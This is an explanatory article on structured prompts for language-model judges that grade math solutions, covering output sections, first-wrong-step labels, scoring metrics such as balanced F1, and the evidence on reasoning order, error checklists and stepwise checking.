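# Structured prompts for language models that grade math solutions: output sections, first-error location and reliability

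## What a structured grading prompt asks for

A language model that grades math solutions, which researchers call a judge, receives a problem, a written solution and a set of instructions, and returns a grade, usually with reasons. In a structured prompt, the instructions specify which sections the judge must write and in what order, such as an assessment of each step, then a verdict, then the number of the first wrong step. The fixed order lets a program extract the grades from thousands of responses and lets a person see what each grade is based on. Researchers use judges to measure how well other models reason and to clean training data, and some prompts have the judge grade the work of human students.

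The judge always gets the problem and the solution, which is usually split into numbered steps of about a paragraph each. The way the solution is split determines which passage a step number refers to. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 model-written solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. They had a language model redo the paragraphs because the original line breaks were too uneven. Some solutions had a break after every short remark, and others ran several arguments together. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) join any step shorter than 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to its neighbour.

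The prompt can also include a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. A reference solution is a known correct solution that the judge can compare with the one it is grading. A marking scheme lists what earns or loses points on that specific problem.

In the output, the written analysis is the reasoning the judge writes before its verdict, and the verdict is its final label or score for the whole solution. The first wrong step is the earliest step that contains an error, and most prompts use −1 when there is none. The prompts otherwise differ a good deal. The prompt in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) also requires a corrected solution identical to the student's up to the first wrong step. A proof-grading prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) requires a whole-number score from 0 to 7, an assessment and a list of errors, but no step number. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge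 gives points, two or three sentences of explanation and key observations.

### Why the final answer is not enough

Comparing final answers takes little effort, and a program can often do it without a judge, but wrong arguments regularly lead to right answers. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, and the reasoning was sound in 39.7%. In one example, an unknown function f satisfies f(0) = 1008 and two inequalities that limit its growth. The model assumed without justification that f was quadratic and got the correct value of 504 for f(2016)/2016.

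These solutions come from models of 2024 and early 2025. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) covers four small open models on problems that they solved only some of the time. A Claude Opus 5.5 judge found errors in 231 (about 11%) of the 2,052 solutions with a right answer. None of these rates should be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. Graders also need to look beyond the final answer because proofs don't have one to compare, and 58 of the 204 problems in Guo and colleagues' dataset ask for proofs.

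### Where the prompts came from

Grading by language model spread in 2023. In *U-MATH*, a set of university-level problems with a companion test for judges, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) already called it the de facto standard for free-form answers, citing 2023 work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues on model judges in general. At the end of 2023, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to the steps of a solution in *Challenge LLMs to Reason About Reasoning*. They collected 3,000 model-written solutions to grade-school problems and their variants. The judge had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the first wrong step and explain the error.

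Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, applied the task to 270 competition problems, each with two model-written solutions. They marked the text of the first wrong step in each solution by hand, counting only objective mistakes such as bad arithmetic or a misread question, not strategies that merely looked unpromising. Their prompt let the judge reason freely and then required a last line beginning "Judgment:", followed by either the sentence containing the first error, copied word for word, or "No mistake". A program could extract the judgment from that line alone. Copying a sentence avoids problems with step numbering, but it fails if the judge copies inaccurately or omits the line. In one setting, Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave an unusable judgment on 197 of 270 solutions.

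Later templates had named sections. Guo and colleagues' templates have the headings "Analysis Process" and "Final Judgment", and the judgment must be the single word CORRECT or WRONG. By 2026 some prompts had replaced headings with formats designed for programs to read. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, allows only a JSON array (a machine-readable list) in which each entry has an item number, a true-or-false value and a step.

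### A worked example

One ProcessBench item shows all of this on a small scale. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote this solution in five steps:

| Counted from 0 | Counted from 1 | Content of the step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | Correct |
| 1 | 2 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | Correct |
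| 2 | 3 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°). | First wrong step |
| 3 | 4 | Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | Valid move from a wrong result |
| 4 | 5 | Therefore n = 28. | Wrong, because of the earlier error |

The mistake is easy to miss because cosine is symmetric about 180°. That symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and the right answer is 152. The solution dropped the minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and so treated cos 208°, which is about −0.88, as equal to cos 28°, which is about +0.88.

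A judge with a sectioned prompt, counting from 0, might write the following.

> **Step-by-step evaluation**
> Step 0: correct. The period of cosine is 360°.
> Step 1: correct. 568 − 360 = 208.
> Step 2: incorrect. The identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) fails at θ = 30°, where the left side is positive and the right side is negative.
> Step 3: the rule is valid, but the step starts from the wrong result of step 2.
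> Step 4: incorrect. The answer 28 depends on step 2; the correct value is 152.
>
> **Verdict:** incorrect
>
> **First wrong step:** 2

If the marking scheme gave one point for the reduction to 208° and two for reaching 152°, the report would also include a line awarding one point out of three.

Step 3 is a carried-forward error, meaning a valid inference from an earlier wrong result. One grader might mark it right because the rule is right, while another might mark it wrong because it doesn't help solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for asking only about the earliest error. Comparing final answers would also have caught the failure in this example, since 28 is not 152, but the judge also identifies where the error occurred and what caused it.

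Zheng and colleagues also print a real critique of this item by the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. It tests the false identity at θ = 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and returns 2, which matches the experts' label. But it wrongly treats cos(360° − θ) = cos θ as a symmetry about 360° rather than 180°, and it never arrives at 152. The critique still gets full credit because the benchmark scores only the returned number. Zeng and colleagues had people read the explanations as well. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 located the first wrong step in 784 of 1,573 flawed solutions and explained the error correctly in 644 of those 784.

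A mismatch in step numbering can spoil a measurement. If the prompt numbers steps from 1 while the experts' labels start at 0, the scoring program marks a judge wrong for finding the false identity and reporting 3, and marks a judge right for faulting the correct subtraction 568 − 360 and reporting 2. ProcessBench and the prompts in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) count from 0, while Theron and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* count from 1. The *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* prompt also uses 0 for the whole solution and −1 for "no relevant step", so those two numbers mean something different there than in ProcessBench. It is probably safest to print the number in a tag around each step, as ProcessBench does, so that the judge copies a label and does not have to count.

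### Agreement and consistency

Agreement is how closely the judge's output matches that of expert human graders. Consistency is how closely the judge's outputs match each other when it grades the same solution again or is given a reworded prompt. People sometimes use "reliable" to mean either one.

A judge can be consistent and still wrong. If it accepts n = 28 on all ten runs, its consistency on this item is 100% and its agreement with the experts is zero. Something similar happened in the CHAMP experiments, where Mao and colleagues gave 540 solutions to Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, once with the reference solution in the prompt and once without. Of these solutions, 444 contained an error, and Llama flagged none of them in either condition. Apart from 12 unusable responses in one condition and 19 in the other, its verdict was always "No mistake". Majority voting, which means grading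 the same solution several times and keeping the most frequent verdict, could not have helped, because the usable verdicts never varied.

Agreement with experts also depends on how much the experts agree with each other. For ProcessBench, at least three annotators had to pick the same step, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five did. High agreement on the remaining solutions therefore covers only cases where most annotators agreed.

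The judge can disagree with the experts by passing a solution or step that contains an error (a false acceptance) or by faulting one that is correct (a false rejection). Strictness, the judge's overall tendency to reject, varies a lot between models. In the data of Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 63% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 13% of them but wrongly rejected 31% of the correct ones.

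### The scores

Exact match is the share of cases in which the judge's output, whether a step number or a point score, equals the experts'. It ignores how far off a wrong answer is, so on the cos 568° item answers of 1 and 4 count as equally wrong. Some authors therefore also report how often the judge comes close. Theron tested the Claude Opus 5.5 judge on 100 flawed ProcessBench solutions, and it named the exact step in 85 and came within one step in 94.

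For points, the usual measure of distance is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the judge's points and the experts'. Large misses dominate the result. On a scale from 0 to 7, a judge that is one point off on every solution has an exact match of 0% and a mean squared error of 1. A judge that is right on nine solutions out of ten but gives the tenth 7 points instead of 0 has an exact match of 90% and a mean squared error of 4.9. Which judge is better depends on what the points are for. The mean squared error also depends on the scale, so 4.9 is a much larger error on a 7-point scale than on a 100-point scale.

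Balanced F1 is the main score of ProcessBench. It combines the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where only the exact first wrong step counts as a success, with its accuracy on correct solutions, where the judge has to report no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

balanced F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that scores 58.4% on flawed solutions and 83.0% on correct ones has a balanced F1 of 2 × 58.4 × 83.0 / 141.4, or 68.6, compared with an ordinary average of 70.7. The difference grows when a judge does much better on one kind of solution than the other. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every correct GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so its ordinary average is about 58 and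 its balanced F1 is 26.8. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything has a balanced F1 of zero.

Judges' scores go out of date quickly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a balanced F1 of 63.6 on the MATH problems of ProcessBench, which are at high-school competition level. Theron's Opus 5.5 judge accepted 97 of 100 correct solutions, which together with its 85 exact locations gives a balanced F1 of 90.6. The two scores are not directly comparable, since Opus was given a reference solution and half of its items were easier GSM8K problems, but the 2024 figure is out of date as a measure of what judges can do now.

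Flaw-detection F1, which Guo and colleagues use, is a different measure despite its similar name. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of rejected solutions that are flawed, and recall, the share of flawed solutions that the judge rejects. The judge does not have to locate the error.

Flaw-detection F1 and balanced F1 cannot be compared, even roughly. Zeng and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both for GPT-4 on the same set of solutions. GPT-4 rejected 1,374 of the 1,573 flawed solutions and 442 of the 1,427 correct ones, which gives a flaw-detection F1 of 81.1. Counting only the 784 flawed solutions in which it also correctly located the error gives a balanced F1 of 57.9.

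Flaw-detection F1 also rises with the share of flawed solutions in the test set. Guo and colleagues had people check 146 competition solutions, of which 88 had unsound reasoning. A judge that marked all 146 WRONG would have a flaw-detection F1 of 75.2 and a balanced F1 of zero. Chernyshev and colleagues use another version, macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for detecting "correct" and "incorrect" solutions. Their judges are also given a reference answer and do not have to locate any error.

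## Written analysis before the verdict

A language model writes its response one token at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A verdict of "incorrect" at the end of a report therefore depends on the analysis above it as well as on the problem and the solution.

In the cos 568° example, a judge that must give its verdict first has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" from the problem and the solution alone. If it writes its analysis first, it can test the false identity before giving a verdict, and once the failed test is in the text, "incorrect" is a much more likely next word. After a verdict, the same test comes too late to change the label, and the judge may not run it at all, because the model tends to continue with an analysis that fits the label it has already written. Putting the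 analysis first does not fully remove this danger, since a judge can still write paragraphs that merely justify a verdict it was going to give anyway.

The same dependence also carries mistakes forward. If the analysis wrongly approves the identity, "correct" becomes more likely, even for a judge that would have rejected the solution without writing anything. For a problem and solution x, an analysis a and a verdict v:

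P(v | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(v | x, a)

The sum runs over all the analyses the judge might write, but a single run produces only one of them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the judge points out the false identity in 60% of its analyses. It rejects the solution 98% of the time after those analyses and 5% of the time after the others. Overall it rejects in about 61% of runs, and two runs give the same verdict only about 52% of the time. Yet within any single run, once the analysis is written, one verdict has a probability of at least 95%. If a prompt raised the 60% to 95% by getting the judge to test the identity, two runs would agree about 88% of the time.

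### Free reasoning and prescribed stages

Researchers call reasoning before an answer chain-of-thought. With a free-form prompt, the judge explains its thinking and then gives a grade. A structured prompt also sets the stages of that explanation. In *RealMath-Eval*, for instance, the judge first compares the student's steps with the marking scheme, then separates correct reasoning from incorrect, and finally adds up the points.

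*Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares the two forms directly, using five judge models and two collections of human-graded competition solutions. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 human gradings of olympiad proofs, and Putnam-AXIOM-Grading has 1,000 annotated solutions to 500 problems. The second collection is named after *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark that uses a program to check only the final answers to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition. AIMS's *Putnam-AXIOM*, a dataset page from a Stanford lab, probably describes the same human grades. It lists two models and 2,500 items, which would be 500 problems times five aspects of the reasoning, each graded 0, 0.5 or 1.

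Judges that reasoned freely before scoring were often less consistent than judges asked for a score straight away, and their performance did not change significantly. Structured reasoning restored the lost consistency and often brought the scores closer to the human grades than direct scoring did. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The invented example suggests why free reasoning might lower consistency. Graders often run judges at settings with little randomness, where a one-word label hardly varies. An analysis of several hundred tokens can diverge at many more points, and a small early difference can change which step the judge examines closely. Fixed stages leave the judge fewer ways to work through the solution. This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from how the models work, and *Rethinking LLM Judges* does not test it.

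The most reliable strategy was comparative prompting, in which the judge explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. Measured by correlation with the human grades, it ranked among the top three strategies on all five models and came first on three. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already used a reference-guided prompt with instructions to identify and correct mistakes. However, correlation does not detect a constant error, so a judge that gives every solution two points more than the experts do would still correlate perfectly with them.

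### Pipelines with several calls

*Rethinking LLM Judges* also reports that three well-known methods that call the model more than once or split grading into phases consistently did worse than simpler strategies. In G-Eval, the model turns the grading criteria into a list of evaluation steps, then scores the work by following those steps. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose errors in the draft, answers them and revises. In Debate, several instances of a model argue about the grade.

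One plausible reason is that each call takes the previous output as its input. If the first call objects to a correct step, the second call's input includes that objection, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the second call will remove it.

Debate can also make judges less consistent outside mathematics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatEval, a debate system in which copies of one model play different roles. The judges chose the better of two answers, and a pair counted as inconsistent if their preference changed when the answers swapped places. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy comparisons and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With the larger Qwen3-30B, the share rose from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy comparisons but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard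 ones. In a RAND study of automated grading, a single prompt with the whole rubric also outperformed more complex pipelines, cutting the normalized error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

*RefGrader* is evidence on the other side. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90 model-written solutions that experts had scored from 1 to 4, and on solutions to 2025 olympiad problems scored from 0 to 7. When grading in a single step, the model reliably flagged incorrect solutions but was poor at assigning partial credit. It did better in workflows that first derived a problem-specific marking scheme from reference solutions and then graded with it.

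These results may differ because of what the extra calls add. Debate adds more opinions about the same solution, while the *RefGrader* workflows add a statement of what each part of the problem is worth. Partial credit requires that information, and the judge would otherwise have to improvise it. A pipeline is probably worth the extra calls only when an early call produces this kind of information.

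### No prompt wins on every problem

*Mixture of Graders* (ICML 2026) compares 13 grading strategies, including direct scoring, structured reasoning and the multi-call pipelines, on the same two benchmarks. Comparative prompting was again the best single strategy on average. However, a retrospective comparison with the human grades showed that the best strategy for a given problem differed from the best fixed strategy in 76% of cases.

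The 76% figure shows how much a grader could gain by knowing the right strategy in advance, which nobody does. It does not by itself show that different problems need different prompts. If all 13 strategies were equally good and their errors were pure chance, one of the other 12 would beat any given strategy on about 92% of problems (12/13, ignoring ties).

The stronger evidence is that a program could predict part of it. *Mixture of Graders* describes a router, a small text model (ModernBERT-large) that picks a strategy for each problem using only features of the problem and the reference, not the student's solution. It was trained on the scores from all the fixed strategies and the human grades. On Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, the router beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge model, reducing mean squared error by up to 27.8%.

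The solutions came from two 2024 models, a Qwen math model and Mistral Large. A router trained on the Qwen solutions also beat the best fixed strategy on the Mistral ones, so its advantage was not limited to one model's solutions. It is less clear whether the router would work on a different kind of mathematics. A school that grades forty solutions to one problem would have little use for it, because there is only one problem to route. The school would do better to try two or three prompts on a few solutions that a teacher has already graded.

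### Experiments that remove or add reasoning

Three studies from 2025 vary the judge's reasoning. The judges mostly choose the better of two answers to a question, and only part of the material is mathematics, so none of the studies is about math grading in the narrow sense.

Feng and colleagues normally asked their judges for a detailed explanation before the verdict, then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. The test set had 650 questions with six answers each, and each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without explanations, consistency fell for most judges on both versions. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B got worse by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

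Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation more, but their figures complicate this. With explanations, Qwen3-30B, supposedly the weaker model, was inconsistent on 41.3% of the hard pairs, compared with 46.7% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-30B therefore started out as the more consistent judge and may have had more consistency to lose without the explanations.

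They also had a model write out its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced the share of inconsistent pairs by 16.1% and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a coherent ranking by 11.0%. They argue that a judge without fixed criteria changes its standards depending on which answers it sees. This supports using structure, since free reasoning lets the standards change from one run to the next.

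Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied the probabilities that a judge model assigns to each possible score from 1 to 9 before it writes one. The written score is usually the most likely digit, called the mode. A program with access to the probabilities can use them to compute the mean score instead.

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. The most likely score (the mode) is 7 for both, but the means are 5.8 and 7.4. When it wrote no explanation, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B gave both answers the same most likely score in 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled better.

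Asking for a brief explanation first concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point range. Once the judge had written out one line of reasoning, the score no longer reflected its earlier uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of the distribution as the score, this loss of information made judges that explained first less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons that involved scoring.

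The size of the effect depends a great deal on the judge and on how the program reads the score:

| Accuracy on RewardBench, scoring one answer at a time | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, mean score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mean score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The explanation made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. Across all four judges, removing it raised accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode, and nearly all of the gain came from the three small models. Most grading programs read a written score, so the 1.4-point gain is the relevant one for them.

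The narrowing also does not mean that the judge has become more consistent. Wang and colleagues had each judge write one explanation, always choosing the most likely token, and then measured the remaining spread. In the invented example above, this spread is tiny in every run, but the verdict changes from run to run. The same mechanism could well produce both their finding and the lower consistency in *Rethinking LLM Judges*.

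*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from reasoning in tests of three small Qwen3 models whose "thinking" mode can be switched on and off. In this mode, the model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it responds. With the same prompt, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by about 10.5 points. Its accuracy on the Reasoning portion, which consists of mathematics and code, rose from 77.1% to 96.1%.

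On the Reasoning portion, thinking took about two and a half times as much computation as the plain prompt. Including seven worked examples in the prompt took almost nine times as much and brought accuracy to only 79.2%. A reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, brought accuracy to 85.7% without any thinking, a little under half of the gain from thinking. On safety questions, where the task is to apply a policy, a rubric was more accurate than thinking (95.3% versus 87.7%).

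### Where the disagreement comes from

| Source | Judge's task | Reasoning tested | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking LLM Judges* | Score one math solution | Free or structured | Free: often less consistent, no significant change in performance. Structured: often closer to human grades |
| Feng and colleagues | Choose between two answers | Detailed explanation | More consistent for most judges |
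| Wang and colleagues | Score answers or choose between two | Brief explanation | Often less accurate when scoring, usually more accurate for small models when choosing |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Choose between two answers | Trained thinking mode | Much more accurate |

The difference between scoring and choosing explains a good part of the conflict, and it appears within Wang and colleagues' data. On the Reasoning portion of RewardBench, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 70.2% to 81.9% when it scored answers one at a time, but lowered it from 78.3% to 64.6% when it chose between two answers. Both comparisons use the mean and the same model and questions. To choose between two long answers, the judge must keep track of both, and a small model seems to need a written analysis to do that. GPT-4o, choosing between the same pairs, was about 91% accurate with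 or without the explanation when a program read its most likely choice.

This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, whose judges also chose between answers, and partly fits those of Jayarao and colleagues. Grading a math solution is usually closer to scoring a single answer, and the evidence that a short free-form explanation raises agreement on that task is weak.

The results also depend on the kind of reasoning. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are 2024 models without special training in long reasoning, and a brief explanation from either is only a few sentences. Qwen3's thinking mode has that training and can work through a calculation, find a mistake and start again. Calling both "chain-of-thought" makes the results look more contradictory than they are. A judge may have to redo part of a proof to find a subtle error, and a few sentences are rarely enough for that.

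Feng and colleagues measure only consistency. Across the 13 models they tested, the less consistent judges also made more errors on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark (a rank correlation of up to 0.89), so consistency is a reasonable guide for choosing a model. But a prompt that makes a particular model more consistent may not make it more accurate, and *Rethinking LLM Judges* reports a case where the two diverged. Wang and colleagues reward a judge for detecting slight preferences, which does not help a grader who needs only pass or fail.

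### Judges that reason before they respond

Most leading models of 2026 reason at length before they write the visible response, often in text that the user cannot see in full. When these models act as judges, the order of the sections in the response matters less than it used to. For example, a grading prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) allows OpenAI's o3-mini to return only a machine-readable record, in which the grade comes directly after the student's ID. An older model would have to choose that grade before writing anything about the proof, but o3-mini has already reasoned about the proof by then, and its grade depends on that reasoning.

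The prompt still matters. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, prescribed stages helped this kind of model most. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it responds even without being asked, so the structured prompt probably helped by specifying what to check and in what order. Dropping the sections because the model reasons anyway may lose that benefit. A safer change is to keep the stages as instructions and shorten the report the judge writes.

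Internal reasoning also seems to improve consistency beyond what a visible explanation provides. Feng and colleagues asked for explanations from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. On the hard mathematics pairs, R1 was inconsistent 27.6% of the time and V3 49.0%. On the easy pairs, the rates were nearly equal, at 14.1% and 14.7%. However, the two models differ in more than their reasoning, and a large Qwen3 model without a thinking mode did slightly better than R1 on the same hard pairs, at 25.6%. When Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, consistency improved, but they describe the gain as minor.

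Newer judges may also gain less from a better prompt, at least on simple verdicts. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof and a marking scheme with each of 200 items from IMO-GradingBench. Three inexpensive open models, including gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the human pass/fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. With 200 items, the test could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. Pass/fail decisions are also easier than assigning partial credit, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with in *RefGrader*.

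Internal reasoning makes it harder to tell how certain the judge is. If a brief explanation already narrows the spread of the probabilities to a fraction of what it was, a long chain of reasoning may leave almost no spread. When a judge puts 99% on "incorrect" after several pages of reasoning, that figure reflects only that one chain. The grader has to run the judge again to find out whether another chain would end differently.

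## Error checklists and separate checks of each step

Prescribed stages set the order in which a judge works, but not which kinds of error it should look for or how much of the solution it should assess at once. An error checklist names the mistakes the judge has to consider. Stepwise checking gives the judge one step per call, and a program combines the verdicts. Guo and colleagues tested both methods in 2025, separately and together, and call the combination ParaStepVerifier.

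### The four templates

The experiment used four prompts. In two, the judge grades the whole solution in a single call, and in the other two it grades one step. One prompt in each pair includes a checklist.

The plain whole-solution prompt has only two sections, "Analysis Process" and "Final Judgment". Under "Analysis Process", the judge must explain "how the proof correctly solves the problem", justify each key operation and verify that the conclusion answers the question. The final judgment must rest on that analysis alone, and any calculation error or logical flaw makes the solution WRONG.

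The checklist is a section called "Error Detection" between the analysis and the judgment. It lists guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. The judge has to check for all five, name any it finds and explain why it is an error in this proof. Any one of them makes the verdict WRONG. Guo and colleagues left calculation errors off the list because a program can often catch them, but the verdict rule still covers them.

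One solution in their dataset shows what a checklist might catch. The problem is to find all non-negative integers m and n for which (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The model worked out the product for n = 0 to 6, added a faulty argument about common divisors and concluded that only n = 0 works. The answer and the products are correct, so a judge that mostly follows the arithmetic will find little wrong. But the model used a few examples in place of a general proof, which is almost exactly the flaw described by the first item on the checklist.

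In the stepwise prompts, each call contains the problem, all the earlier steps, the step under review and all the later steps. The judge may read ahead to see where the argument is going, but the step has to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. If V(sᵢ) is 1 when step i passes and 0 when it fails, the verdict on a solution S with n steps is the product

V(S) = V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ)

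so one failed step fails the solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* applies the same rule to 200 model-written proofs of olympiad and Putnam problems.

The method's formal definition assumes that the earlier steps are valid. But the calls run in parallel, so the judge reads those steps before they have been checked, and the prompts don't cover what to do if one is wrong. This hardly affects the overall verdict, because one failed step is enough to reject the solution, but it makes the number of failed steps a poor count of the errors. The single-step prompt in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* removes the ambiguity by instructing the judge to assume that the earlier steps are correct. It also includes the correct final answer and omits the later steps.

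### What each part added

The dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 problems: 86 from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 56 from an online forum for competition problems. The graduate students who labelled the reasoning had official solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people. The judges received only the problem and the solution to be graded. QwQ-32B wrote some of the solutions and also served as a judge, so it graded some of its own work.

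The scores below are flaw-detection F1, which does not require the judge to locate the error.

| Judge | What the judge grades per call | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Whole solution | 52.91 | 66.67 |
| | One step | 57.56 | 74.29 |
| o1-mini | Whole solution | 60.75 | 65.16 |
| | One step | 68.64 | 71.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole solution | 62.75 | 77.05 |
| | One step | 71.62 | 82.63 |
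| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Whole solution | 75.89 | 82.78 |
| | One step | 73.68 | 83.39 |

Averaged over the four judges, the checklist added about 10 points and checking each step in a separate call added about 5, and neither gain depended much on the other. For o1-mini, however, separate calls helped more than the checklist. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, separate calls lowered the score by 2.2 points without a checklist and raised it by only 0.6 with one.

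Separate calls also cost more. The full method cost about 2.6 times as much as the plain prompt for every judge, with an average of five steps per solution. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the estimated cost of grading the dataset rose from $0.37 to $0.97. With the calls run in parallel, grading time rose from 0.40 to 0.51 hours. It would have taken 1.11 hours to run the calls one after another.

Guo and colleagues note that this $0.97 judge matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.26 with the plain prompt and cost $9.32. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.78 with the checklist in a single call, so most of this low-cost performance comes from the checklist. They did not try separate calls with Gemini 2.5 Pro or o1 because of the expense.

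The evidence for checking each step separately looks strongest on long solutions. When both conditions included the checklist, separate calls raised QwQ-32B's score from 72.22 to 84.85 on solutions of more than seven steps, and from 66.67 to 85.71 on those of more than nine. The comparison on solutions of more than nine steps rests on very few cases. Scores such as 85.71 (6/7) and 88.89 (8/9) would fit a group with only four flawed solutions, and QwQ-32B's 19-point gain would then come from catching one more of them. There is somewhat more evidence for the gains on solutions of more than seven steps, but the difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was under two points.

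### Better detection or a stricter judge?

The plain prompt is an odd baseline because it requires the judge to explain how the proof *correctly* solves the problem, which encourages the judge to defend the solution. The checklist may work partly by counteracting this, making the judge stricter but no better at telling good reasoning from bad. The stepwise prompts also tell the judge to identify any break in the logic, while the whole-solution prompts do not, so the two differ in more than whether each step is checked separately. Guo and colleagues did not test a neutral plain prompt or one that simply said "look for errors", either of which would have helped to separate these effects.

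Flaw-detection F1 cannot settle the matter, because a judge that always writes WRONG scores 75.2 on the 146 problems with a final answer. But the published scores also cover the 58 proofs, as the IMO results show. If all 62 IMO solutions were flawed and a judge rejected k of them, its F1 would be 2k/(k + 62), and every IMO score in the ablation has that form (65.22, for instance, corresponds to k = 30). The published shares of the error types fit 132 flawed solutions and 72 sound ones. On that mix, always writing WRONG would score 78.6, and only three of the sixteen scores in the table are higher.

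The same arithmetic, applied to the published scores, gives the number of solutions each judge rejected. Guo and colleagues do not report these counts. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 132 flawed solutions the judge rejected, and the second is how many of the 72 sound solutions it rejected.

| Judge | Whole, no checklist | One step, no checklist | Whole, checklist | One step, checklist |
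|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50 and 7 | 59 and 14 | 74 and 16 | 91 and 22 |
| o1-mini | 65 and 17 | 81 and 23 | 72 and 17 | 86 and 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 and 8 | 82 and 15 | 94 and 18 | 107 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 and 25 | 91 and 24 | 113 and 28 | 113 and 26 |

QwQ-32B became much stricter with the full method. It caught 41 more flawed solutions than with the plain prompt, but its false rejections rose from 7 to 22. Its F1 rose by 21 points, but the simple average of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions rose by only 5, from 64 to 69. For the other three judges, that average rose by 4 to 8 points.

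Separate calls without a checklist did especially little to help QwQ-32B tell flawed solutions from sound ones. It rejected 16 more solutions than with the plain prompt, 9 flawed and 7 sound. Of the 147 solutions it had accepted with the plain prompt, 56% were flawed, so rejecting 16 of those at random would have caught about as many flawed ones.

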